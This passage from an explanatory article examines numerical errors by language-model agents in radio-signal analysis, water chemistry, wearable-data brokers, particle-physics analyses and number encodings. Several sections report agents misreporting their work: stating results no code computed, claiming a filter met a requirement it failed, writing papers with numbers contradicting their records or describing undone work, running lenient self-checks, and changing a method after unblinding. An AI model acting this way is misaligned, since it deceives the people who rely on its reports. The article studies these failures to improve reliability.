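The comparison still favours the program. The people who wrote it had also designed the benchmark and knew which kinds of signal and question to expect, while the models had to work this out within 15 turns. No human engineers took the test, so nobody knows how an expert would score under the same conditions.

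The scoring also makes the fifth level look worse, because later parts of a problem earn nothing if the model has identified the wrong signals earlier. In one problem, GPT-5.5 missed two of the six transmitters and lost 43 points this way. The rule is reasonable, since a careful design for the wrong transmitter is useless, but a score of 21.2% doesn't imply that four fifths of the individual steps were wrong.

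### The right number for the wrong transmitter

Zhang, Ji and colleagues found that models failed more often because they attached a correct measurement to the wrong transmitter than because they didn't know a formula, which rarely happened. In one recording, GPT-5.5 measured two overlapping signals at 1.85 and 2.35 megahertz and found the first to be 1.8 times as strong as the second. Had it swapped the two strengths, both would still have been measured correctly, but an engineer would have tried to protect the wrong signal from interference.

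Models also rarely went back to an earlier step when a later result made no physical sense. BPSK and QPSK are two common ways of encoding data. BPSK carries one bit per symbol, and QPSK carries two. A model that mistakes QPSK for BPSK gets half the true data rate and then uses that rate to decide whether the link will work, so its answer can be wrong even if every later calculation is correct.

At the hardest level, models often went wrong even earlier, when detecting the signals. One part asked for a filter that isolates one of two overlapping signals, and 527 of 560 attempts scored zero. In 427 of them, the target was missing from the model's list of signals, and 390 of those lists had merged the two transmitters' signals into one.

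### A survey before the analysis and a check after it

ReconPilot, a method from the same researchers, adds a step at the start and end of the analysis. First, a program that is the same for every problem estimates the background noise and lists the frequency bands where the power is at least four times higher. The program doesn't report how many signals a band contains, because a wrong count would mislead the model from the start. The model then does its analysis as before, and uses the last three of its 15 turns to check its answers for missing parts, wrong units and implausible values.

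| Model | Without ReconPilot | With ReconPilot | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.4% | 70.4% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.2% | 74.8% | 17.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 82.7% | 3.8 |

The strongest model gained least, although its score at the hardest level rose from 34.5% to 48.2%. To separate the effects of the two steps, the researchers tested each one alone with Gemini 3.5 Flash:

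| Version | All levels | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 57.2% | 46.3% | 47.2% | 28.3% |
| Survey only | 68.8% | 87.8% | 77.9% | 11.0% |
| Check only | 70.2% | 83.1% | 61.3% | 35.2% |
| Both | 74.8% | 89.2% | 72.2% | 33.1% |

At the hardest level, the survey alone lowered the score from 28.3% to 11.0%. The researchers think the list of bands led the model to name signals it couldn't separate, and nothing caught the mistake afterwards. They tested this on one model and 40 problems, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the result suggests that accurate extra information can make an analysis worse.

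The check alone helped at every level, although it was meant to work without new code. A review of finished answers can't add new measurements, so part of Gemini's low score at the second level probably came from incomplete answers rather than a poor choice of method. Adding the check to the survey lowered the score at the fourth level from 77.9% to 72.2%, which the researchers attribute to having fewer turns left for the analysis.

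GPT-5.5 tried one problem with and without the survey, and the results suggest why the survey can help. The survey listed four bands, which the model had also found without it. But the survey came with an instruction to count the signals within each band, which led the model to a fifth transmitter hidden under a radar sweep. The check then led it to the sixth.

### When a subtraction destroys the digits

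A program can use the right data and the right formula and still give a wrong answer because of rounding. Computers store most measurements as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The usual 64-bit format keeps about 16 digits, and the 32-bit format keeps about 7.

Suppose a sensor reports air pressures of 101,324, 101,325 and 101,326 pascals. Their variance is (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.667. A textbook shortcut gives the same result by subtracting the square of the mean from the mean of the squares:

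10,266,755,625.667 − 10,266,755,625 = 0.667

With seven significant digits, the same subtraction becomes

10,266,760,000 − 10,266,760,000 = 0

and the program reports that the pressure never changed. This is called cancellation. The leading digits of two nearly equal numbers cancel, and the rounding has already removed the digits that differ. In practice, 32-bit numbers of this size are 1,024 apart, so the shortcut could also give a variance of 1,024, or even −1,024, which is impossible. The remedy is to subtract the mean from each reading first. The numbers to square are then −1, 0 and 1, and seven digits are plenty.

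Models can produce many such remedies but don't apply them reliably. Nguyen, Sundararajah and Gulzar (2026), in *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software*, asked four models to rewrite 2,037 formulas so that they lose less accuracy but keep their mathematical meaning. One formula contained 1 − cos u. If u is 0.00000001, the cosine is so close to 1 that 64-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1, and the subtraction gives 0. Claude Opus 4.8 replaced the term with 2 sin²(u/2), which is mathematically equal and gives the correct 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

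Herbie, a conventional program for this task, improved 93.7% of the formulas. Together, the models improved 67.2%, and Claude Opus 4.8 alone improved at most 45.5%. But the models improved 79 of the 129 formulas that Herbie couldn't, usually by recognising a known identity, as in the cosine example.

The greater danger is a rewrite that changes the formula's meaning. Nguyen and colleagues first discarded rewrites that had dropped variables or all of the formula's conditions. Even among the rest, they report, over 46% were not equivalent to the original. The share depended heavily on the model:

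| Model | Rewrites that kept the structure but were not equivalent |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34% to 36% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 37% to 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49% to 51% |
| Phi4 14B | 56% to 58% |

These figures probably overstate the danger for ordinary measurement data. The researchers nested simpler formulas inside each other to build test formulas that averaged 76 operations, and many inputs ranged up to about 10³⁰⁸. The test may also reject some good rewrites, because it compares the results of the original and rewritten formulas and uses a more precise calculation only when the difference is small. A rewrite that corrects a large error could therefore count as not equivalent.

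Models had particular trouble with long constants. The best model improved 22% of the formulas that contained them, while Herbie improved 88.1%. GPT-OSS receives the constant −5.99633501014107895267e1 as 12 tokens, and one wrong digit changes the formula. A model that types a sensor's calibration constants into a program could also get a digit wrong, and the program would still run normally.

### Copying the result into the answer

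After the program prints the correct value, the model still has to copy it. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, using PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. The agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions, and the researchers later reran all 11,007 of the agents' simulations to find the source of each wrong answer.

In one case, the simulator wrote the same pH as 2.751 in its full report and as 2.75065 in a short file that GPT-5.1 had requested. The model read only the short file, truncated the value instead of rounding it, and chose 2.750. When truncating and rounding led to different options, GPT-5.2 chose the truncated value in 26 of 35 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 35.

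The agents computed the correct value about as often when they had to open the report themselves as when the prompt included it. However, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were less likely to give that value as their answer when they had to open the report. Telling them to round correctly didn't help, but when they were told to answer from the report, they gave the right answer in 99% of the cases where they had read the correct value.

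An error of 0.001 in a pH is harmless in most laboratories, and it mattered here only because the options differed in the last digit. Some agents made the more serious mistake of skipping the report and answering from a file of their own that contained a different quantity.

Longer reports also contain real numbers attached to the wrong thing. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced numbers in 18 research papers written by AI agents back to the agents' files. Of 211 reported results, 53 had no proper support. Only 6 of these were missing from the files, while the other 47 were real values that belonged to something else. One paper reported that a method needed 1.57 times as many operations, but the matching 1.57 in the files was a running time in seconds. Another gave the baseline's score as the new method's score.

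This is the same kind of error as the right measurement for the wrong transmitter. A check that looked only for whether each number appeared somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported results, so a reader has to find out which run produced a number and what it measured.

### Results that no program computed

Sometimes a model reports a number it did not compute. In one of the radio problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash ran two programs. The first printed only the size of the file, and the second crashed. The model then stopped, with 13 turns left, and reported that a transmitter sent 1,000,000 symbols per second. The true rate was 350,000. It used this guess in several later answers and lost 32.5 points out of 100 as a result. Checking only whether the model had run code would not have caught the error.

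Another part of the radio test asked for 32 symbols from an overlapped signal, and all 560 attempts scored zero. Of the 503 answers the scoring program could read, 408 contained only the four ideal values given in textbooks. Zhang, Ji and colleagues conclude that the models filled these in after failing to recover the signal. The four values alone don't prove this, because a working decoder may also round each noisy symbol to the nearest ideal value. But none of the answers was right, while a separate decoder recovered the symbols perfectly in 34 of 40 problems.

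Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark that produced the papers with misattributed numbers, looked for such problems in complete research projects. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, and GPT-6 Astra compared every paper with the agent's code and records. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed this check. These are the number of papers with each problem, for all the agents and for three of them:

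| Problem | All 135 papers | Claude Fable 5 (15) | Claude Opus 5.5 (15) | GPT-6 Astra (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers contradict the records | 85 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Claims of work that was never done | 68 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Results written into the code but presented as computed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers as well as the others, so its low numbers need checking by another model. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5. It passed 12, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 6, but it also rated the papers by OpenAI's agents highest. The failure rate therefore depends on the judge, though newer models seem to make far fewer false claims.

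Outright invention of data appears to be rare. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a borderline case in which an agent had to combine the results of several studies of weight gain but couldn't read the tables in one source because they were images. The agent estimated the missing averages from scraps of text and assumptions, entered them in its program, and reported the combined effects with confidence intervals. The program ran correctly, so the output looked as precise as if every value had been measured. *DSAEval* (2026), a test of data-science agents, also found final reports that the executed code did not support.

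### The conclusion does not follow

An agent can also misjudge what its own output means. In one of the research projects, Claude Fable 5 planned experiments at two settings but left four of the experiments out of the list of runs to start. It then wrote a program that used the same incomplete list to check whether everything had finished. The program printed "41/41", and the agent concluded that no results were missing. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 projects and found overly lenient self-checks of some kind in 58.

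Even a direct check helps only if the model runs it. In the radio test, the filter had to keep at least 80% of the target signal. Of the 19 designs the scoring program could evaluate, 15 kept 77% or less. In all 15 cases, the model reported that its design met the requirement, although it had the recording and could have measured the share with a few lines of code.

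## Which parts of the work should be left to fixed software?

Many of the silent errors above came from programs that a model had just written and nobody had tested. A laboratory can avoid some of them by giving the model fixed software to call. For the question of whether the sample is radioactive, there are three ways to split the four jobs between the model and the computer:

| Arrangement | Reading the counts | Calculating | Choosing the calculation | Judging the result |
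|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads the data | Model | Model | Model | Model |
| The model writes code | The model's program | The model's program | Model | Model |
| The model picks a tested operation | Fixed software | Fixed software | Model, from a list | Model |

In the last arrangement, the model might call a function named compare_runs and supply only the file name and the labels "background" and "sample". The function adds up each run, calculates the uncertainty and stops with an error message if either run doesn't have twelve readings. If an early version mistook the first reading for a column name, someone has fixed it, and the fix applies to every later call. But compare_runs doesn't show whether the count rate drifted during the run, which a physicist might want to know.

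### From a question to a short packet

*AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested this arrangement on data from smartwatches and similar devices. Its system is a broker, a program that sits between a person's records and the model that answers questions about them. Suppose someone asks on 25 November how many steps they took in the seven days ending yesterday.

The answering model passes the question to the broker. There, a second language model, the planner, turns it into a typed query, a form whose fields accept only certain kinds of value:

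| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Measure | Steps |
| Operation | Aggregate |
| Period | 18 to 24 November 2026 |
| Statistic | Total |

The planner receives the question and a catalogue of 15 measures, but no readings. It can choose among eight operations, including totals and averages, trends, comparisons between two periods, and checks against a threshold. If it writes "recently" as the period, the software rejects the query.

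Tested code then does the calculation, following rules that a model might not apply. If a phone and a watch both counted steps on the same day, the code uses only one count. It never fills gaps in the data, and it marks days with too few hours of readings.

Finally, the broker sends the answering model a packet of at most 400 tokens. For a person whose device recorded only four of the seven days, the packet gives a total of 29,680 steps and a note that the true total is unknown. The answering model writes its reply from this packet.

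The broker also protects privacy. Users decide which measures a model may query, and the software releases the least detailed answer it treats as sufficient, sometimes only a yes or no.

### What the broker changed

Kodathala and colleagues invented ten people with 45 days of data each and asked ten questions about each person. Most of the data had a realistic flaw, such as missing days or two devices counting the same steps. Nine models answered all 100 questions in three ways, with raw context, with open tools and with the broker. With raw context, the prompt contained all 45 days of data. With open tools, the model could fetch any daily values but had to do the arithmetic itself.

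| Model | Raw context | Open tools | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 44% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 72% | 68% | 95% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 72% | 65% | 94% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78% | 94% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91% | 88% | 95% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 91% | 92% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 82% | 87% | 98% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| All nine | 83% | 82% | 97% |

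The answering model couldn't write and run code in any of these conditions, so the study compares only the first and last arrangements in the opening table. It can't show whether tested operations are more accurate than programs the model writes itself.

The broker helped weaker models most. Most of them had a larger model as the planner, which may explain part of their gain. A larger planner can't explain the 35-point gain of Llama 3.3 70B, which was its own planner.

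With the broker, GPT-6.2 Astra answered four more questions correctly than with raw context, and Claude Fable 5.2 answered two more. Differences this small could be luck. Gemini 4 Neon seems to have gained more, but 18 of its raw-context runs reached the limit of 4,000 output tokens without an answer. On the questions it did answer with raw context, it was about as accurate as with the broker. If all runs that reached the limit without an answer are left out, the average gain across the nine models falls from 14 points to 11.

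Some of the gain came from the rules about devices. In one case, gpt-oss-120b added a phone's step count to a watch's and reported 11,405 steps instead of 7,409. The addition was correct, but the phone had counted steps that the watch had already recorded.

The gap was largest when models had to say whether heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, had risen, fallen or stayed flat over four weeks. They were right 44% of the time with raw context, 57% with open tools and 100% with the broker. The broker fits a straight line and reports a trend only if the slope is at least 2.5 times its uncertainty, a result that random scatter alone would produce about once in 50 tries.

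Kodathala and colleagues point out that the reference answers match this rule. Only two of the ten people had a trend built into their data, and "flat" was the right answer for the other eight. A model that answered "down" because it found a slight decline between the first and last weeks was wrong. This makes the broker's 100% less impressive, but the models' scores are still poor, since always answering "flat" would have scored 80%. Without this question and the runs that reached the token limit, the broker's average gain over raw context is 7 points.

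Most of the remaining errors occurred in the final judgement, which the broker left to the answering model. With the broker, 28 of the 29 wrong answers in 900 runs came after the model had received a packet. Given the same packet with the incomplete step total, Mistral Small 3.1 correctly answered that the total was unknown, while Llama 3.3 70B reported 29,680.

For the strongest models, the broker mainly reduced the amount of personal data in the prompt, from a median of 11,630 characters per question to about 1,000. It also cut the cost of a correct answer from about 8 cents to 3 for Claude Fable 5.2, but slightly raised it for GPT-6.2 Astra.

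### Questions written by someone else

The researchers built the broker and wrote the questions and scoring rules used to test it, so its results on other people's questions are stronger evidence. PHIA's developers, whose code-running agent for wearable data was mentioned earlier, had published 4,000 questions with reference answers. The researchers chose 120 that the broker's operations could answer and gave them to the same nine models.

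PHIA's reference answers count "the last seven days" as eight days. The researchers therefore scored the answers twice, once by the wording of the question and once by PHIA's own answers. These are the results by the wording:

| Model | Raw context | Open tools | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% | 66% | 45% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 67% | 59% | 52% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65% | 64% | 46% |
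| Llama 3.3 70B | 55% | 38% | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 43% | 50% | 50% |
| All nine | 56% | 55% | 50% |

The two strongest models on the researchers' own questions did clearly worse with the broker than with the raw data. The broker's design caused about half of its errors here. In 191 of the 593 wrong answers, as judged by PHIA's reference answers, the user had asked how many days met some condition. The software computed the number, but its privacy rule allowed it to release only a yes or no. In another 108, the planner asked for "heart rate", which the user had not shared, although the user had shared the "resting heart rate" that PHIA's answer used.

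Kodathala and colleagues then changed the broker to release counts and, when it refuses a measure, to suggest a related one. They also gave the planner clearer instructions about dates. On 120 new PHIA questions, the revised broker and raw context both averaged 55% across six open-weight models. But Llama 3.3 70B scored 60% with the broker and 45% without it, while gpt-oss-120b scored 52% with it and 70% without it. The researchers did not retest GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 on PHIA, so there is no evidence that the changes closed the gap for the best models.

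### Where physicists draw the line

*Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) classifies 31 particle physics systems in which agents analyse data. In 19 of them, the agent writes most of the scientific code itself, and in the other 12 it fills in settings for established software or calls tested functions. Menzo and colleagues suggest letting agents write code freely while a method is still changing, and turning each step into a tested operation with a version number once the method has settled.

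*Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents* (Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looked for Higgs bosons decaying into two photons, using public data from ATLAS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider. Fixed software, a program called Snakemake, controlled only the order of the steps, and a language model wrote the code for each one. Over 219 trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, the code was right 58% of the time for preparing the data, 88% for separating signal from background, and 74% for sorting collisions into categories. If failures in the three steps were independent, all three would succeed in about 38% of attempts.

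Errors still occurred within steps that ran in the right order. Each simulated collision has a weight, roughly the number of real collisions it stands for. In 41 of the 93 failures in data preparation, all the weights were zero, so none of the collisions counted. In 23 failures across the three steps, the model created dummy data. The model succeeded most often in the step that mainly required calling a function the researchers had provided. That fits the case for using tested operations, though the steps also differ in other ways.

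In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had an agent repeat a published simulation study of quantum entanglement at CEPC, a proposed collider in China. The agent inspected software, wrote scripts and suggested explanations when something looked odd, but a number could enter the results only through a script that always gives the same output for the same input. The researchers also recorded a checksum (a short code that changes if the file changes) for each input file, and a person had to approve any change to the main simulation.

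The agent's results agreed with the four published values to within about 2%. The researchers had fixed the method before the comparison and told the agent not to use the published values, though it could still have looked them up. The agent then investigated why the simulated detector distorted the result. In a trial with 1,000 simulated collisions, one selection rule seemed to have a large effect. The effect shrank under the final definitions, and the researchers based their estimate on 200,000 collisions instead.

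Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, turn this practice into a general rule. One of their ten requirements is that people can trace every numerical claim to code that ran. In their framework, PhysKit, fixed programs compute the agreed measures of success and run checks, while agents propose hypotheses and interpret results. Fixing the measure in advance prevents an agent from improving its score by changing how it is calculated. They describe six successful projects, including one in which an agent set up a magnetic resonance spectrometer, but leave a quantitative test of the framework to future work. Their results and those of Gao and colleagues therefore don't show how much of the accuracy came from the fixed parts.

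*BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026), which describes a toolkit for exact calculations, sets the strictest rule. Claude plans the work and runs the programs, but the programs compute every number and symbol. Some use ball arithmetic, which stores each number as a midpoint with a proven margin of error. In the earlier example of three air pressures, where rounding gave a variance of 0, ball arithmetic at the same precision would give a margin of error of a thousand or more, so the user would know the result was useless.

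When BootLoops has no suitable program, Claude writes one and tests it on cases with known answers before adding it to the toolkit. The project gained about a hundred programs this way for one class of integrals in particle physics.

Schwartz writes that no result depends on the model's judgement. That is plausible for an integral, which has one correct value that a separate program can compute to hundreds of digits. It would be much harder to achieve when deciding, for example, whether a bearing is failing, because no program can compute the right answer independently.

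### Can agents run the whole analysis?

In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (March 2026), Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues argued that most of these systems restrict agents too much. Their framework gives Claude Code a short request and general guidance on how physicists carry out an analysis. The agents choose the method, write the code and draft the report, and other agents review the work. A person steps in only once, to approve "unblinding", which means revealing the decisive data. Physicists keep these data hidden until their method is final so that they can't adjust it to get the answer they expect.

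In a June 2026 revision, which used Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers compared nine of the agents' results with published values. Eight were within two standard deviations of the published values. The ninth, the width of the Z boson (a measure of how quickly it decays), was 3.4 standard deviations too low, apparently because of an imperfect correction for collisions that the selection had missed.

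Agreement with a published result means less when the uncertainty is large. One analysis measured how often Higgs bosons decay into tau particles, on a scale where 1 is the rate that standard theory predicts and 0 means no signal. The agents got 1.20 ± 1.13, and the published value is 1.01 ± 0.41. With an uncertainty that large, a result of 0 would also have agreed with the published value. The public data contain only part of what the original researchers had, which explains some of the difference in precision.

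The agents' first result after unblinding was 0.34. They then replaced an assumption about background collisions with a direct measurement, which moved the result to 1.20. The new method may well be better, but the agents adopted it after seeing the decisive data, which blinding is meant to prevent.

Another mistake in the same analysis supports the case for fixed software. The agents wrote their own test of how well their statistical model matched the data, and an error in it made every match look nearly perfect. When they later switched to the standard test, the main result passed only narrowly. Even Moreno and colleagues already require established software for many calculations, and their framework automatically flags impossible values, such as negative numbers of collisions. They disagree with the other groups mainly about who should choose the method and how often a person should check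 it.

Badea, Bossi and colleagues (2026), in *Using Agentic AI Without Losing the Physics*, recommend much closer supervision, with the agent doing the technical work in small pieces while a physicist makes the choices and checks every step. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Analysis of CMS Open Data*, followed a similar plan, with OpenAI's Codex writing the code and physicists reviewing each of five stages. They measured how often proton collisions produce a particle called the J/ψ, in 39 ranges of momentum and direction. The ratio of their values to the published ones averaged 1.000, but the individual ratios had a spread of 0.215, so a typical value was off by about a fifth. Some of that is random scatter, since the team used about a twelfth as much data as the original study. In collisions of lead nuclei, their values were 16% too high on average.

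These studies show that agents can take a standard analysis from raw data to a plausible result, with close supervision or with very little. They don't show which level of supervision gives more accurate results, because nobody ran the same analysis with both. Moreno and colleagues ran each analysis once and say that others should reproduce the results before treating them as definitive. When they repeated the Higgs analysis with GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, those two models and the original one got different values, and Claude's was negative.

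In the most direct comparison, by Faroughy and colleagues, no agent working alone reliably beat their physicist working with Claude. They write that the bottleneck in such work is often judgement about conventions, normalisations and which discrepancies matter. In *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a physicist judges that, as of August 2026, AI was still worse than a competent researcher at extracting physics from data, but the gap was "not very wide".

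### The price of fixed operations

Fixed operations only work for questions that someone foresaw. Of PHIA's 4,000 questions, 2,163 need something that the AskWearables broker doesn't offer, such as a median, a standard deviation or the share of a night spent in deep sleep. Kodathala and colleagues included 60 of these in their main test and counted "unknown" as correct. Models answered "unknown" 84% of the time with the broker and 48% with raw context.

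But 26 of those 60 questions had answers that a program could have computed from the data. Refusing to answer these counted as correct under the study's rules but left the user without an answer. Models with raw context usually tried to work out the answer, and matched PHIA's in only 54 of 234 attempts. A model that could run Python could compute a median with one line of code.

Users can see when the system refuses a question, but they are less likely to notice when it turns an unforeseen question into the nearest available query. A simple planner that matched keywords produced a query for 1,558 of the 2,163 questions that the broker couldn't answer. Llama 3.3 70B refused all 400 unsupported questions in two samples, but its instructions listed the kinds of question to refuse, and the researchers had taken that list from PHIA. The result doesn't show what the model would do with a kind of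 question that wasn't listed.

Supported questions can go wrong in the same way. In a test with real Fitbit data, a question asked whether someone's resting heart rate had changed over 28 days. The planner chose 54 days instead, and the packet reported a steady rate, but the correct answer was that it had risen. The code's result was correct for those 54 days, and the answering model had no readings to check it against. A fixed survey can also mislead a model. ReconPilot's survey, used without its final check, more than halved a model's score on the hardest radio problems.

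Even tested operations can give a wrong result when an agent combines them. Cui and colleagues needed the distance a particle travels before it decays. The published study of proton collisions measures it from the centre of the region where the beams cross, while the study of lead collisions measures it from the point of each collision. A function written for one study would run normally on data from the other but return a different quantity. Menzo and colleagues note that checking the form of a call doesn't catch such mistakes. They propose attaching a machine-readable description of units, conventions and limits to every operation, so that software can compare the descriptions before passing a result from one operation to the next. Particle physicists have no shared system of this kind for agents yet.

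A system can also offer tested operations and let the model write code when none of them fits, as BootLoops does. Users then need to know which method produced a number, because a median from a tested function looks the same as one from code the model just wrote.

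## Can training or a different number format remove the weakness?

Besides handing calculations to code or fixed software, researchers have tried to improve the language model itself by changing the format of the numbers it receives or training it further. These changes fix particular errors, and small networks built with them add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. But most of them require training a new model, and a program remains the easier way to get an exact total from a log.

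### Single digits, groups of three and commas

The simplest change is to the tokeniser. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for each number of up to three digits. It cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens improved arithmetic. Bie and colleagues found more misalignment errors in models with single-digit tokens, but those models also differed in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

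Tokenizing each digit separately uses more of the context window than grouping up to three digits per token. If every punctuation mark and line break is also a token, the pump-log line `14:00:05,71.3,2.41,0.08` takes 24 tokens with single digits and 18 with groups. At one line per second, a day of that log takes about 2.1 million tokens with single digits or 1.6 million with groups, and both exceed a window of 1 million tokens.

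For existing models that group digits in threes, users can add commas to long numbers so that the groups line up. In Singh and Strouse's *Tokenization counts* (2024), this raised accuracy on sums from 75.6% to 97.8% when the prompt included eight solved examples. It requires no training, but it doesn't help with three-digit readings, and in a comma-separated file 1,234,567 looks like three columns.

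### Last digit first, with place values marked

When a model writes a sum in the usual order, the first digit depends on carries it has not yet worked out. Writing the numbers backwards solves this problem. For example, 412 + 588 = 1000 becomes 214 + 885 = 0001. The model adds the units first (2 + 8), writes 0 and carries 1, so it has each carry before it writes the next digit.

The network must also know which digits belong in the same column. Transformers receive a position signal with each token, and it usually marks the token's place in the whole text. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, added a signal that restarts with every number. They call these signals Abacus embeddings:

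| Reversed sum | 2 | 1 | 4 | + | 8 | 8 | 5 | = | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Abacus signal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Every units digit gets a 1, every tens digit a 2 and every hundreds digit a 3. During training, the numbering starts from a random value between 1 and 100, so the network also learns the signals for the 60th or 90th digit, although its training numbers have at most 20 digits.

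These networks got 92.9% of longer sums, with up to 100 digits, exactly right. Accuracy rose to 99.1% when McLeish and colleagues also fed the input into every layer and reused some of the layers. Reversing the digits addresses carry errors and the Abacus signal addresses misalignment, the main errors that Bie and colleagues found in large models.

Sensor logs contain long lists of short numbers, and the method did worse on long lists. McLeish and colleagues trained networks to sort up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits. On numbers of up to 30 digits, the Abacus signal raised accuracy from 55% to 69% compared with another position method. On lists of up to 30 numbers, it lowered accuracy from 21% to 10%. They trained the networks only on such exercises, so the results don't show how the signal would affect a model that also has to read ordinary text.

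### xVal: one vector multiplied by the reading

Two readings can be close in value but have mostly different tokens. For example, a tokeniser that groups digits splits 69.9 degrees into 69, a decimal point and 9, and 70.1 degrees into 70, a decimal point and 1. *xVal* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023) instead represents every number with the same vector, multiplied by the number's value.

Suppose a bearing's temperature averages 65 °C with a standard deviation of 10 °C. The software subtracts the average from each reading, divides by the standard deviation, and multiplies the shared vector by the result. In this example the shared vector is (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), but a real one has hundreds of entries.

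| Reading | Scaled value | What the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| 69.9 °C | 0.49 | (0.245, −0.49, 0.98) |
| 70.1 °C | 0.51 | (0.255, −0.51, 1.02) |

xVal gives similar readings similar vectors. This suits temperatures, pressures and orbits, where a small change in the input usually causes a small change in the result. It also helps the network handle values that were missing from its training data. When Golkar and colleagues tested models on the size of a planet's orbit, with answers that lay in a gap in the training data, xVal's squared error was one twenty-fifth that of the best text format.

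The network also outputs a single number instead of a string of digits. If it produces 0.50 when the correct value is 0.49, the software converts this to 70.0 °C instead of 69.9 °C. Training penalises the square of the error, here only 0.0001, so it does little to correct the last digit.

Golkar and colleagues measured the effect by asking networks to look up a number in a list, with values between −3 and 3. Their comparison format had a separate token for each three-digit value and power of ten, 28,800 in all:

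| Format | Mean squared error | Exact to three significant figures |
|---|---|---|
| One token per value | 0.007 | 99.9% |
| xVal | 0.003 | 6% |

The token format was almost always exact, but its rare errors were large. The typical xVal error was about 0.05 standard deviations, which is half a degree in the bearing example and would be about one count for Geiger counts with a standard deviation of 20. Most such answers would fail an exact-match test but pass with a 5% tolerance.

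xVal's advantage on real data was small. In a forecast of surface temperatures, its typical error was 1.23 °C, compared with 1.36 °C for the best text format after the same training time. A much simpler network that used one weather station at a time reached 1.25 °C.

xVal also handles only a limited range of values. Networks rescale their internal vectors, which distorts very large ones, so xVal needs values between about −5 and 5. If a peak temperature of 1143.7 K is scaled down to 5, residuals of 3.2e-07 and 3.2e-01 on the same scale both end up close to zero. Golkar and colleagues tried using several vectors for different magnitudes, but this tended to make the network worse at handling values missing from its training data.

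### Exact values in a single token

In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tried to encode each number as a single token, as xVal does, without losing digits. Their BitTokens use the bits of a number's floating-point form. For 1143.7, these bits record a plus sign, the power 2¹⁰ and a factor of about 1.1169, stored to many more digits. Small models trained with this format learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly.

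Kreitner and colleagues argue for a new number format because current models calculate inefficiently. They tested eight leading models of 2025, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. The models were nearly perfect at addition and sorting, but needed 5,000 to 30,000 reasoning tokens for a single hard calculation, such as a multiplication or a standard deviation. The researchers call both reasoning chains and tools "crutches", because a model that uses a tool has to recognise each calculation, set it up and wait for the result.

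That objection matters most when a model needs many intermediate estimates while it reasons, and little for a log, where one program handles every reading in the same way. Even if a model received each reading as one exact token, it would still have to keep track of its position in a list of 3,600 readings.

### What further training can change

Developers have to make most of these changes before training because a model's parameters depend on the tokens it was trained with. If the tokeniser starts splitting 411 into three digits, or xVal replaces it with a scaled vector, the later layers receive inputs they were not trained on. Developers would then have to repeat much of the training, which is expensive for a large model.

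Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, can make some repairs:

- **Number vectors.** *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that simple probes could read the values of number tokens almost perfectly from the vectors of several open models. Some arithmetic errors came from vectors that strayed from the usual wave pattern, and moving these back into line improved accuracy.
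- **The penalty for errors.** Standard training treats 412 and 999 as equally wrong when the right answer is 411. Dutulescu and colleagues describe a 2025 method that penalises distant answers more and improves arithmetic.
- **An extra marker.** Dutulescu and colleagues put a marker before each number, with a vector calculated from the number's value. The ordinary digit tokens stay, so the model gets both size and digits. They report better results than their baselines on numbers of up to seven digits, but the method doubles the cost of training.
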